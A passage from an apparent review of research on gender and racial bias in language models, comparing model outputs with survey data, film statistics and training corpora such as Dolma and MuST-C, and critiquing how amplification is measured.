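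The comparison with journalists is indirect because no human editors judged the same 20 cases. Press coverage also depends on things the experiment left out, such as photographs, police publicity and what rival outlets are reporting. Editors given only a written list might choose differently than newspapers have.

Long and colleagues suggest that post-training may have overcorrected for historical bias, or that the models associate racial labels with vulnerability. Either explanation would fit the weak effect of names. Researchers who assumed that models copy the press would have predicted the wrong direction for the effect.

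### Stories from the same prompts

Evidence from fiction is also mixed. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) pairs stories by Reddit users with stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same prompts. Both sets associated female protagonists more with appearance and less with intellect than male ones. The model's stories were more positive overall and varied less, so a study that scored only tone could mistake a cheerful style for a change in how the stories portray women.

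*Experimental Narratives* (2023) compares human stories with 80 written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' stories had 76 female characters and 57 male ones, a larger share of women than in the human stories. All the prompts were about someone who creates an artificial human and falls in love with it, which is too narrow a subject to support a general claim. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites another study in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women even in some male-dominated fields.

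### Direct answers and generated media in four countries

A larger study, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026), found a shift towards men, mostly in languages other than English. It compared what models say about gender roles with whom they cast in those roles. The team, led from the World Bank, first asked 695 people who most often performs each of 22 roles in their country. Of these, 260 were in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. The roles were 12 occupations, such as engineer and cook, and 10 domestic activities, such as caring for elderly relatives. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

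The survey recorded beliefs, but for American occupations these had a correlation of 0.95 with labour statistics. In India the correlation was 0.89 for formal jobs and about zero for informal ones, where official surveys tend to undercount women. The respondents, recruited through Facebook advertisements, were younger, more urban and more educated than the general populations of their countries.

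The researchers then tested eight models in two ways:

1. They put the survey question to each model and converted its answer to the same scale.
2. They asked for a film, podcast, video or image featuring, for example, "an Indian person" working as a cook. A female protagonist scored +2, a male one −2, and a response with no clear gender 0.

Direct answers tracked the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.1 and versions of Llama and Mistral. The other three were adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. Across all eight, switching from direct questions to generated media moved the score by 0.72 towards men (95% interval 0.34 to 1.10), equivalent to 18 percentage points on a four-point range.

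The result held when Kazemi and colleagues scored the direct answers with three other methods, which gave shifts between 0.42 and 0.58. The shift remained, at about three-quarters the size, when they reduced the direct answers to the three values available for generated media.

Most of the shift came from prompts in local languages.

| Country and prompt language | Male share, direct answers | Male share, generated media |
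|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |

In English, the shifts for India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant. An English-only audit would have missed the largest effects. The four English figures for generated media are identical, which would be very unlikely if they came from separate sets of stories. They may be a single pooled figure, in which case we can't tell from them whether naming a different country changes the result.

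Grammar may explain some of the Hindi result. The published example of a Hindi prompt uses masculine verb forms, which normally go with the Hindi word for "person", so it is less neutral than its English equivalent. But Yoruba has no grammatical gender, and its shift was almost as large.

The changes for individual roles do not look like exaggerated stereotypes. These figures convert the published averages for all eight models into male shares:

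| Role | Male share, direct answers | Male share, generated media |
|---|---|---|
| Primary teacher | 7% | 38% |
| Caring for the elderly | 11% | 43% |
| Cook | 21% | 74% |
| Waiter or bartender | 64% | 85% |
| Medical doctor | 70% | 58% |
| Engineer | 82% | 76% |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% |

Men's share was higher in the generated media than in the direct answers for 15 of the 22 roles, especially those that the models had described as female. Women's share rose in several male-dominated roles. The average distance from parity across all 22 roles fell from 26 points to 15. Combining the languages may overstate that fall, because a role cast mostly with men in Hindi and mostly with women in English would appear near parity. Even so, the pattern looks more like a general preference for male protagonists than a strengthening of each role's stereotype. The figure for cooks is the least reliable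 because, according to the paper, the Yoruba translation confused cooks with police officers.

Instructions to balance the genders, or not to default to a man, made seven of the eight models overcorrect towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 under the first instruction and to −0.09 under the second. Asking for realistic demographics avoided this but did not reliably bring the output closer to the survey.

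### The resemblance to film and television

For the five general-purpose models, the male share rose from 44% in direct answers to 66% in generated media. Kazemi and colleagues compare this with film and television, where the male share is about 75%, and suggest that the models reflect the media they learned from.

Other counts put the male share lower. TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women* reports that women had 33.6% of speaking roles in 2025's 100 highest-grossing films, leaving about 66% for men. *Representations of Gender and Sexuality in Youth Media* gives the usual ratio as 1.5 to 2 male characters for each female one, or 60–67% male.

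Leading roles are more comparable to generated protagonists, but the figures for them vary more from year to year. San Diego State University's *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World* found that 53% of top American films in 2025 had male protagonists and 29% had female ones, while the rest had ensembles. Excluding ensembles, 65% had male protagonists. The USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Hollywood moves from leading to falling behind on gender equality* found a woman or girl in a leading or co-leading role in 39 of the top 100 films of 2025, down from 55 the year before. Depending on the count, the models' 66% is either well below the figure for film and television or almost identical to it.

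A match with scripts would not show that the models learned the pattern from them. The pattern would match news about as well, since the Global Media Monitoring Project found that 74% of the people in print and broadcast news were men. A model could also have learned from novels, biographies or web pages to make people male when their gender is unspecified. The makers of GPT-5.1 and the Llama and Mistral models have not published the training text, so nobody else can check how many scripts it included.

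Two of the study's results count against a simple version of the explanation. English-language film is abundant and heavily male, yet the models' English output was close to gender parity. Post-training might have corrected the skew in English but not in Hindi or Yoruba, though the study did not test this. The share of women in individual roles also differs from film. Kazemi and colleagues cite an international film study in which women were 15.7% of doctors and healthcare managers and 9.5% of political officials. In the models' generated media, women were about 42% of doctors and 33% of legislators.

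The best hint that training text matters comes from UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model whose developers trained it on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only model to shift towards women, by 0.26. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on the same base, shifted 0.75 towards men. The two models also worked in different languages, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training data. A cleaner experiment would be to train copies of one model on text with different amounts of film and television writing, then give each copy the same prompts.

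## What comparisons with the training text have found

Few studies have compared a language model with the text it learned from, and their results conflict. The largest study reports that a base model exaggerated the male skew in its training text, but a difference in counting rules could account for most of the increase.

### GPT-2 and a sample of its training text

Bommasani and Liang made an early comparison using GPT-2 Medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model. They measured how far eight professions, including nurse and pilot, leaned towards women or men in three places:

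- **Training text.** They took a sample from the same source as the corpus and counted the passages that mention a profession alongside words for only one gender.
- **Internal representations.** These are the lists of numbers that GPT-2 computes for each word as it processes a text. The researchers read them with a probe, a small program that learns from passages people have labelled and then predicts the label of a new passage from the numbers alone.
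- **Generated text.** They counted passages in 250,000 texts that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, using the same rule as for the training text.

They concluded that the representations amplified the gender bias in the training text, but that the generated text was slightly less biased than the training text. The difference between the generated text and the training text varied widely by profession, from 0.003 to 0.119 on a scale where a profession with only one gender scores 0.5.

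The result for the representations may come partly from the probe. The probe was trained on human labels, which on English Wikipedia put the professions about 10 points further from parity than word counts did, and word counts were the measure used for the training text. The researchers found a similar gap when they applied a probe to BERT's representations of Wikipedia text, with seven of the eight professions scoring further from parity than they did by word count.

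The comparison between training text and generated text is fairer because it used the same counting rule for both and had no prompts to match with the corpus. But it covered only eight professions, which is too few to support a general claim.

Bommasani and Liang warn that a bias in the representations could be absent from generated text but still affect the model's behaviour after further training. If so, a test of GPT-2's output alone would miss it. Their experiment included no further training, so it did not test this possibility.

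### OLMo 7B and the Dolma corpus

The fullest comparison comes from Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?* They studied OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3 that learned from 2.46 trillion tokens of an open corpus called Dolma. Their method had four steps:

1. Search Dolma for documents that mention each of 220 occupations, aiming for 100,000 documents per occupation.
2. Split the documents into sentences and find those in which the occupation appears with any of 15 female words ("she", "wife") or 15 male ones.
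3. Give 23 prompts about each occupation to the base model and two post-trained versions. With 50 responses per prompt in each of four decoding settings, this produced just over 3 million responses.
4. Label a response female if it contains only female words and male if it contains only male words, and discard the rest.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma, and homemaker leaned furthest, at 84.8%. The table shows the averages, in percentage points, for the corpus and the three versions of the model.

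| | Dolma | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from parity | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |
| Change in women's share compared with Dolma | – | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

At face value, the base model amplified the bias in its corpus by 10 points. Its shares for individual occupations correlated strongly with Dolma's, so the order of occupations was roughly the same, but the model wrote about fewer women.

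Thaler and colleagues also published the changes in women's share for 22 sectors of the economy. The first column of figures below is calculated from each sector's distance from parity. The others show the published changes in percentage points.

| Sector | Women in Dolma | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 13% | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
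| Architecture and engineering | 19% | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Life and social science | 26% | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 29% | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Cleaning | 52% | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Personal care | 58% | −5.6 | +3.4 | +18.2 |

The base model's figures look more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of each stereotype. Women's share fell in all of the 22 sectors except cleaning, which includes homemakers and housekeepers. Personal care leaned female in Dolma, so the fall there brought it closer to parity. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar shift in their tests on COCO.

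Some occupations that leaned female may still have become more so. Average distance from parity rose by 10 points while women's share fell by only 8.5, and a uniform shift towards men could not have raised the distance by more than the share fell. But the researchers averaged the model's distances over many prompts and settings, which can inflate them when results fall on both sides of parity.

### The counting rule

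Thaler and colleagues describe counting gendered words differently in the training corpus, Dolma, and in the model's responses. In Dolma, they looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation, and their formula counts every one. In the model's output, they looked at the whole response and discarded it if it contained words for both genders. The appendix lists the words, occupations and prompts, but it leaves unclear whether they also excluded Dolma sentences that contained words for both genders.

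This matters because texts about workers often mention other people. Suppose 20% of the workers are women in both the corpus and the output. Every text has one gendered word for the worker, and half also have one for another person, who is equally likely to be a woman or a man.

- Counting every gendered word gives 30% women, because the other people pull the result towards parity.
- Counting only single-gender texts gives 20%, because the rule discards the same proportion of texts about women as of texts about men.

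A researcher who used the first rule for the corpus and the second for the output would find 10 points of amplification even if the model had copied its corpus perfectly. That is as large as the rise Thaler and colleagues reported. The distortion can be larger when texts contain more gendered words, as in the earlier example, where the share of women fell from 30% to 7% with three independent words.

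If the Dolma count did exclude mixed sentences, the distortion would probably be smaller, but it might not disappear, because a whole response usually has room for more gendered words than one sentence does. Using 3 million responses reduces random error but doesn't correct for the difference between the two counting rules. The base model may well exaggerate the biases in its corpus, but this study does not establish that it does.

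The evidence for a shift towards women after post-training is stronger. In examples like these, changing the rule can make a majority look larger or smaller but doesn't turn a majority of men into a majority of women. The final model reversed the majority in several sectors, including engineering and science.

### Other reasons for caution

The baseline also doesn't match the prompts. The 15 female words include "female" and "woman", so the corpus count includes phrases such as "female engineer", while the prompts never state a gender. In Seshadri and colleagues' study of Stable Diffusion, restricting the comparison to training captions that resembled the prompts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. A similar adjustment could shrink the gap for OLMo, or widen it if writers in Dolma state men's gender more often than women's. Ten of the 23 prompts also praise or criticise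 the worker, as in "The negligent [occupation] fails at", while the baseline includes all kinds of sentences.

Several of the 220 occupation words, including "model" and "conductor", have other common meanings. Thaler and colleagues retrieved the documents with a search engine, so the sample may not be random.

The published figures do not always agree. Fine-tuning raised women's share in architecture and engineering by 20.7 points, which should bring it to about 40%, yet the paper lists the same model as only 1 point from parity in that sector. Weighting the 22 sectors equally also gives an average rise of about 33 points for the final model, compared with the published 27.1. The direction of change is clear in each case, but its exact size is uncertain.

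### Decoding settings

Thaler and colleagues tested four decoding settings. One drew words in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and the others favoured likely words in different ways:

- **Top-k** sampling considered only the 40 most likely words at each step.
- **Top-p** sampling considered only the most likely words that together had 90% of the probability.
- **A temperature of 0.7** made likely words more likely and unlikely ones less so.

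In a regression, the decoding setting and the type of prompt together explained 2.2% of the variation in women's share for the base model, 2.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.7% for the final model. Both factors were statistically significant, but Thaler and colleagues judged their practical effect to be very small.

A factor can explain a small percentage of the variation and still change the average meaningfully. Most of the variation is between occupations, because women's share differs so much between jobs such as homemaker and carpenter. Suppose that share has a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations, and switching from one decoding setting to another lowers it by 5 points in every occupation. The choice of setting would explain only about 1.5% of the variation, even though 5 points is more than half of the base model's gap from Dolma.

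The average women's share under each setting would answer the question more directly. Women's share fell most in farming and manual work under all four settings, so the lean towards men did not depend on an unusual setting. No setting made the model always choose the most likely word, so the study did not test the most extreme case.

### Post-training and the same distance on the other side

The first post-trained version went through supervised fine-tuning only, while the final version also went through preference training.

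Dolma and the final model are both 25 points from parity on average, but this average does not show direction. Most occupations leaned male in Dolma, and the final model wrote about more women than men in many of them, so post-training did not restore the balance of the corpus. In life and social science, the corpus was 24 points from parity on the male side and the final model was 31 points away on the female side.

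Construction and repair work remained mostly male even in the final model. Post-training raised women's share almost everywhere but left some stereotypes in place. Gadhia and colleagues found the same combination in Olmo 3.

Differences in prompt wording may explain some of the change from the base model, as in Gadhia and colleagues' tests. The base model continued fragments such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", while the post-trained versions answered requests such as "Describe the profile of a person who works as" a given occupation.

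The two post-trained versions received identical prompts, so comparing them gives the study's cleanest result. Women's share rose by a further 16.6 points between them, which points to preference training as the cause. Thaler and colleagues did not analyse the post-training data, so they cannot say whether the preferred answers mentioned more women or the increase arose another way.

### Disease, race and clinical notes

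Medical text allows a similar test for race. *Cross-Care* (2024) examined associations between diseases and demographic groups in a limited part of a pretraining corpus. Thaler and colleagues count it among the first studies to link pretraining data directly to bias in a model. They also note that such work has mainly measured associations inside models rather than in generated text.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* tested ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with further training on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 hospital patients. The audit placed descriptions such as "Black female" in 98 sentences from the notes, hid one word in each, and measured the probability the model gave to words such as "agitated" or "refused". It compared this with the probability the model gave to the same words when the description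 was of a White man, then checked whether each difference had the same sign as the corresponding difference in the notes.

The audit reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) contradict the notes, and calls this bias amplification. But a difference with the opposite sign reverses the pattern in the notes rather than exaggerating it. For example, "refused" appears 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes on Black patients and 7.75 times in notes on White patients, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. If anything, the model weakened an association between Black patients and refusing treatment.

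The results tables list only 17 of the 32 findings. One compares White women with White men and can't be checked against the corpus figures, which are not divided by gender. Of the other 16, 13 contradict the published corpus rates, so the claim that many signs disagree holds for the listed findings.

The corpus rates seem to rest on very little text. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 tokens, the rate that one occurrence in 2,400 tokens would give. The rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76, equivalent to one occurrence in 2,100 tokens. If the samples are this small, "agitated" appears once in the Hispanic sample and never in the Asian sample.

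Even in the larger samples, the sign of some differences is almost a matter of chance. "Agitated" has a rate of 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for White patients. The figures for Black patients are consistent with a sample of about 13,000 tokens, in which the word would appear six times. If it appeared five times, the rate would fall to 3.85, below the rate for White patients, and two contradictions would become agreements. The same is true of "agreed", so four of the 13 contradictions depend on a single occurrence of one of these two words.

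The audit also gives two conflicting sets of figures for "compliance". In its main table, the word is more common in notes on Black patients (7.69 against 5.17), but in the appendix it is more common in notes on White patients (8.21 against 6.43). A comparison of signs would give opposite results depending on which pair is correct.

Some tests on the model's side used only a few sentences. The published test statistics imply that the result for "confused" comes from five sentences and the result for "agitated" from nine.

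A more basic difficulty is that the corpus figures and the model's test results measure different associations. The corpus figures use the race recorded in a patient's file, whether or not the note mentions it. That file was not in the training text, so the only hospital notes from which ClinicalBERT could learn these associations were those that state a patient's race. Doctors may state it more often for some patients or conditions than for others. ClinicalBERT had also learned associations from BERT's original training text. A researcher could separate these influences by counting only the notes that state a patient's race and running the same test on BERT before its clinical training.

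### Gender in speech translation

English speakers can say "I have become a student" without revealing their gender, but an Italian translation needs either *diventata* (feminine) or *diventato* (masculine). *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* compared the gendered forms that speech-translation models produced in Spanish, French and Italian with how often each form appears in MuST-C, their only training corpus.

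On average, masculine forms made up 68–71% of the occurrences of these terms in the training text. When the main model, a Transformer, produced a feminine form, that form was the less common one in 86–92% of cases, depending on the language.

Those percentages are weaker evidence against simple copying than they look. The masculine form was more common for roughly 90% of the translated terms, so almost any feminine translation would use the less common form. Across the three languages, the model chose the feminine form for 53% of terms whose feminine form was more common (58 of 109) and 42% of the others (443 of 1,043). This comparison is a better check, and a term's frequency seems to have a modest influence.

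The speaker's voice matters more. The model chose the correct form for 77–81% of feminine terms and 91–94% of masculine ones, which would be impossible without information from the audio. Masking parts of the recordings showed that the model often connects a gendered term to the speaker through words such as "I", and that it uses cues across a wide range of sound frequencies, not just pitch.

Because the model can also use the speaker's voice, the gap between its translations and the corpus does not measure amplification. A model that identified every voice correctly would produce feminine forms half the time for equal numbers of men and women, even if its corpus were 70% masculine. Errors are more informative. The Transformer misgendered women two to four times as often as men, as one would expect if it used masculine forms by default when the voice was unclear.

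Another set of models, Conformers, made less use of the voice. They got only 39–50% of feminine terms and 73–77% of masculine terms right. If half the terms were feminine and half masculine, feminine forms would make up about 31–39% of the models' output, close to their 28–32% share of the training data. That would be consistent with the models defaulting to the overall gender balance in that data.

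The study also removed the audio to isolate what the model had learned about the target language, and found a strong preference for masculine forms. This preference is the right one to compare with the corpus because no voice can influence it. The comparison would still need better corpus counts, because the test concerns people talking about themselves, but the study counted every occurrence of a form. *Diventato*, for example, can also describe a male friend or a grammatically masculine object.

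### Which verdicts depend on the method

The table brings together the main comparisons of language models with training text, including three described in earlier sections.

| Study | Model and corpus | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordia and Bowman | Small recurrent networks, Penn Treebank | The same word counts in both texts | Slightly less skewed than the corpus |
| Wang and Russakovsky | BERT, Wikipedia (part of its corpus) | Predicted pronouns against co-occurrence counts | Weak evidence of amplification |
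| Bommasani and Liang, representations | GPT-2, sample from the same source | Probe against word counts | More skewed, possibly because of the probe |
| Bommasani and Liang, generated text | GPT-2, sample from the same source | The same word counts in both texts | Slightly less skewed |
| Thaler and colleagues, base model | OLMo 7B, Dolma | Words in sentences against single-gender responses | More male, but the rule could explain much of the gap |
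| Thaler and colleagues, final model | OLMo 7B after post-training, Dolma | As above | Many occupations reversed towards women |
| ClinicalBERT audit | ClinicalBERT, hospital notes | Signs of differences between groups | Signs often disagree; no test of amplification |
| *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* | Speech-translation models, MuST-C | Chosen gender against each term's usual gender | Mostly follows the voice; no test of amplification |
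| Belem and colleagues | 28 models, word scores from The Pile | Whether "he" and "she" are about equally likely | Models often favour one pronoun; no test of amplification |

The two comparisons that counted words the same way in the model's output and the training text found slightly less skew in the output. The three that found more skew, or weak signs of it, used one method for the model and another for the training text. In two of these three, the method used for the model is known to give more skewed results. The difference in methods could therefore explain much of the disagreement.

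The mismatch in counting may not fully explain why the results differ, because the studies that used the same counts on both sides also used smaller and older models. OLMo 7B could actually exaggerate its corpus where GPT-2 did not. Thaler and colleagues have published their code, so another team could split the model's responses into sentences and count them exactly as the original study counted Dolma. If the gap stayed near 10 points, the next step would be to count only the Dolma passages that resemble the prompts. Comparing the model with its corpus at many points in training, as Yahia and colleagues did, could then show when the gap appeared.

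The results in the last three rows conflict with the others mainly because the studies measured different things. A model can reverse the sign of a difference, respond to a speaker's voice or prefer "he" in a neutral sentence without exaggerating any bias in its training text.

The shift towards women after post-training is harder to attribute to differences in method. It appears in both OLMo 7B and Olmo 3, and it continued between versions that were given identical prompts and whose outputs were counted the same way. The shift also runs against the corpus's male skew, so testing a finished assistant gives little evidence of whether its base model amplified that skew.

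## Why a model can become more skewed than its data

A language model that fits its training text perfectly, and samples each word according to its predicted probabilities, reproduces the proportions in that text. A model can therefore amplify a bias only if it departs from this ideal. Decoding can make likely words even more likely, the model may learn the text imperfectly, and post-training can move it away from the text. Some of the training text may also be the output of an earlier model.

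### Why a perfect fit leaves shares unchanged

Suppose 70% of the training passages that open in a certain way continue with "he" and 30% with "she". If the model gives "he" a probability of q, its average error on these passages, measured by the usual training loss, is:

loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.611, when q = 0.7. It rises to 0.639 at q = 0.8, so training pushes a model that exaggerates the split back towards 0.7.

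The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. A model whose probabilities match the corpus at every step therefore generates whole texts in the same proportions as the corpus. When a researcher supplies the opening words, the proportions match only those among corpus texts that begin with the same words.

### How decoding sharpens a majority

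Many applications run a model at a temperature below 1. For two words with probabilities p and 1 − p, a temperature of T gives the first word a new probability of:

p′ = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T. A 70/30 split has odds of 2.33. At a temperature of 0.7, the power is 1.43, so the odds become 3.36 and the split becomes 77/23. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the more likely word approaches 100%.

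The table applies that temperature, Thaler and colleagues' top-p setting and the likeliest-word rule to a choice between "he" and "she".

| Model's probability of "he" | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p at 90% | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 55% | 100% |
| 70% | 77% | 70% | 100% |
| 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

For a single choice like this, all three rules either leave the majority unchanged or strengthen it, whichever gender it is. They would make engineers more male and nurses more female, so they are a poor explanation for a model that writes about more men in almost every field.

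Thaler and colleagues judged the effect of decoding on OLMo 7B to be very small. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, which covers a single choice between "he" and "she", whereas a long text contains many pronouns. Once a story has called the engineer "she", the later pronouns are almost determined, so lowering the temperature changes them little.

The effect of sampling on the overall skew also depends on the words before the first pronoun. Suppose half of a model's stories about engineers open on an oil rig, where "he" has a probability of 95%, and half open in a university laboratory, where it has a probability of 45%. Overall, 70% of the engineers are men. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes the two probabilities to 98.5% and 42.9%, which raises the overall share of men only slightly, to 70.7%. Always choosing the most likely pronoun would make every engineer on the rig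 a man and every engineer in the laboratory a woman, giving an even split overall.

Names can even reverse the effect. Suppose 60% of a model's characters are men, split evenly among 60 names, and 40% are women, split evenly among 10 names. Each man's name then has a probability of 1%, and each woman's name 4%. A temperature of 0.7 favours the more likely names and raises women's share to 55%. Always choosing the most likely name would make every character a woman. The simple calculation should be most accurate in a test that fixes the opening words and stops at the first pronoun.

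### What happens when a model learns imperfectly

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used image classifiers to study imperfect learning because they could control the bias in the data exactly. They randomly split the categories in standard image collections into two classes, then inverted some of the images to create two groups. In one setting, they inverted 80% of the images in one class and 20% in the other. They used Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric to check whether the classifier's labels were more strongly linked to inversion than the true labels were.

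A classifier that could detect only whether an image is inverted would do best by giving every inverted image the most common label for such images. It would be right 80% of the time, but the share of inverted images with that label would rise from 80% in the data to 100% in its predictions. This can happen even if the classifier estimates the true probability exactly, because it always outputs the most likely label. The same thing happens when a language model always chooses the most likely word.

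The classifiers relied less on this shortcut as they learned to recognise the objects. With the 80/20 link, amplification was strongest early in training, then fell, and rose slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the classifiers had to detect inversion and the objects defined the groups, the classifiers weakened the link early in training. In another experiment, each image blended two photographs, one for the class and one for the group. The classifiers weakened the link when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when the group photograph was much more visible than the class photograph.

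Small networks amplified bias strongly, probably because they relied on the easy clue. Amplification was lower in medium-sized networks but rose again in the largest ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that large networks used the group to become more confident in answers they could already reach from the object. More training data generally reduced amplification, but very small training sets also reduced it, perhaps because the networks memorised incidental details and never learned the link.

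A language model that samples its words should respond differently to poor learning. If it has only a weak clue to a worker's gender, it will write about a mixture of women and men. Suppose men are 70% of all the people in a corpus, 90% of the engineers and 20% of the nurses. A model that had learned only half of each job's difference from the average would portray 80% of engineers and 45% of nurses as men. Both figures are closer to the 70% average, and a job with equal numbers of women and men would become 60% male. Poor learning could therefore explain some of a general lean towards men, but not a further fall in women's share of jobs that were already more male than average.

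Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived formulas for how model size, training time and regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) affect bias. But they use "amplification" for a gap in accuracy. They compare the gap between two groups when one model learns from both with the gap when each group has its own model:

ADD = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

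R₁ and R₂ are the errors on the two groups, f is the shared model, and f₁ and f₂ are the separate models. If the separate models have errors of 10 and 14 and the shared model has errors of 8 and 16, the gap doubles from 4 to 8 and ADD is 2. A language model could have a gap like this and still portray roughly the right proportion of engineers as women.

The theory covers linear models and a simplified neural network. Sharing one model between groups generally widened the gap when the model had more parameters than training examples and narrowed it when the model had fewer. In the first case, longer training widened the gap further, up to a limit. The gap could widen even when the two groups were the same size.

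According to the theory, there is almost no amplification early in training, whereas Hall and colleagues found the most amplification then. The two results are compatible because the group was a clue to the answer in Hall and colleagues' experiment, and an early model could use it, while the part of the theory about training time assumes there is no such clue. Neither study is enough to predict whether a language model of a given size will exaggerate the link between men and engineering, but both give reasons to test models of more than one size and at more than one point in training.

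### Counting models and transformers

*From n-gram to Attention* (Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou, 2025) tests whether a language model's design affects how biased it becomes. An n-gram model predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. A transformer, the design behind today's large models, can draw on much more of the preceding text. The researchers trained 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers on Wikipedia text from 2018, 2020 or 2024, sometimes adding stereotyped sentences. They then scored the models on CrowS-Pairs, where 50% counts as unbiased.

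They concluded that n-gram models are highly sensitive to context length and that transformers are more robust. With add-one smoothing, the n-gram models' average score on plain Wikipedia was 50.6% with one previous word of context, 40.6% with three and 25.7% with five.

The low scores probably come from ties rather than from a bias against stereotypes. Add-one smoothing gives every word the same probability after a sequence that never occurs in the training text. Two sentences of the same length can then receive identical scores, and the study's formula counts a tie as a preference for the less stereotypical sentence. Kneser-Ney smoothing, which falls back on shorter sequences, kept the average scores between 48% and 51%.

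Kabir and colleagues also report that the effect of the added sentences varied by type of bias, with stereotypes about sexual orientation amplified disproportionately. There were at most 1,000 added sentences, compared with 1.5 million from Wikipedia. Like other CrowS-Pairs results, the scores don't show whether either design exaggerates the bias in its corpus.

### When stereotypes appear in training

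Yahia and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar collection of sentences, to test more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during or after training. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the stereotype scores rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of base training and then stayed fairly stable. In a separate run from the same starting point, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of the length of the full run.

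To connect the scores with the training text, Yahia and colleagues calculated how much more strongly a word was associated with the stereotypical wording than with the alternative:

ΔPMI = PMI(u, s) − PMI(u, a)

Here u is the word that both sentences share, such as "Italy", while s and a are the words that differ, such as "lazy" and "diligent". The researchers counted two words as co-occurring if they appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the corpus. They correlated ΔPMI with the model's preferences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no positive correlation before training but a consistent one from step 2,000 onwards. In OLMo 2 1B, the correlation rose sharply early in training and then changed little.

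The model seems to pick up these associations while learning the basic patterns of the language. Across 40 checkpoints from base training, its CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with its ability to predict the last word of a passage.

A stable score does not rule out amplification later in training, because each pair of sentences counts once, whether the model assigns the stereotypical version slightly more probability or ten times as much. If one wording were twice as common as the other in the corpus, and the model went from assigning it twice the probability to ten times, the score would not change.

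Chance also causes some differences between models. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, but the scores for physical appearance, which come from only 72 pairs, differed by as much as 19 points.

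A model trained on a mixture of two corpora, 75% from one and 25% from the other, scored 63.5% on StereoSet, while models trained on either corpus alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%. The 1.6-point gap between the mixture and the higher-scoring single corpus is weak evidence that mixing created a skew that neither corpus produced alone. The gap may be due to chance, because it compares two single runs and StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds.

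### Swapping pronouns during training

A correlation between a model's bias and its corpus does not prove that the corpus caused the bias. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) provided causal evidence by repeating part of the training on altered text. They took four Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 7% of training on the same documents in the same order, changing only the masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21%.

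The change reduced stereotypical answers at every model size on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotypical jobs. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs scores for gender also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. General language ability barely declined.

The experiment also suggests that late training text can influence a model out of proportion to its share of the corpus. If a third of the gendered pronouns in the original text were feminine, making all of them feminine for the last 7% of training would raise the feminine share across all of training to only about 38%. Most of the pronouns would still be masculine, yet the largest model's preference reversed. A model could therefore end up more skewed than its corpus on average because the most skewed documents came last,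 without exaggerating the skew in those documents.

Biderman and colleagues replaced every masculine pronoun with a feminine one, which changed both the overall frequency of "she" and its links with particular jobs. The results cannot separate the effects of these two changes. They also do not show amplification, which would require several versions of the experiment. For example, researchers could swap 10%, 20% and 40% of the masculine pronouns in passages about engineers, then check whether the share of women among engineers in the model's output changed more than the share in the text.

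### How post-training can shift shares but keep stereotypes

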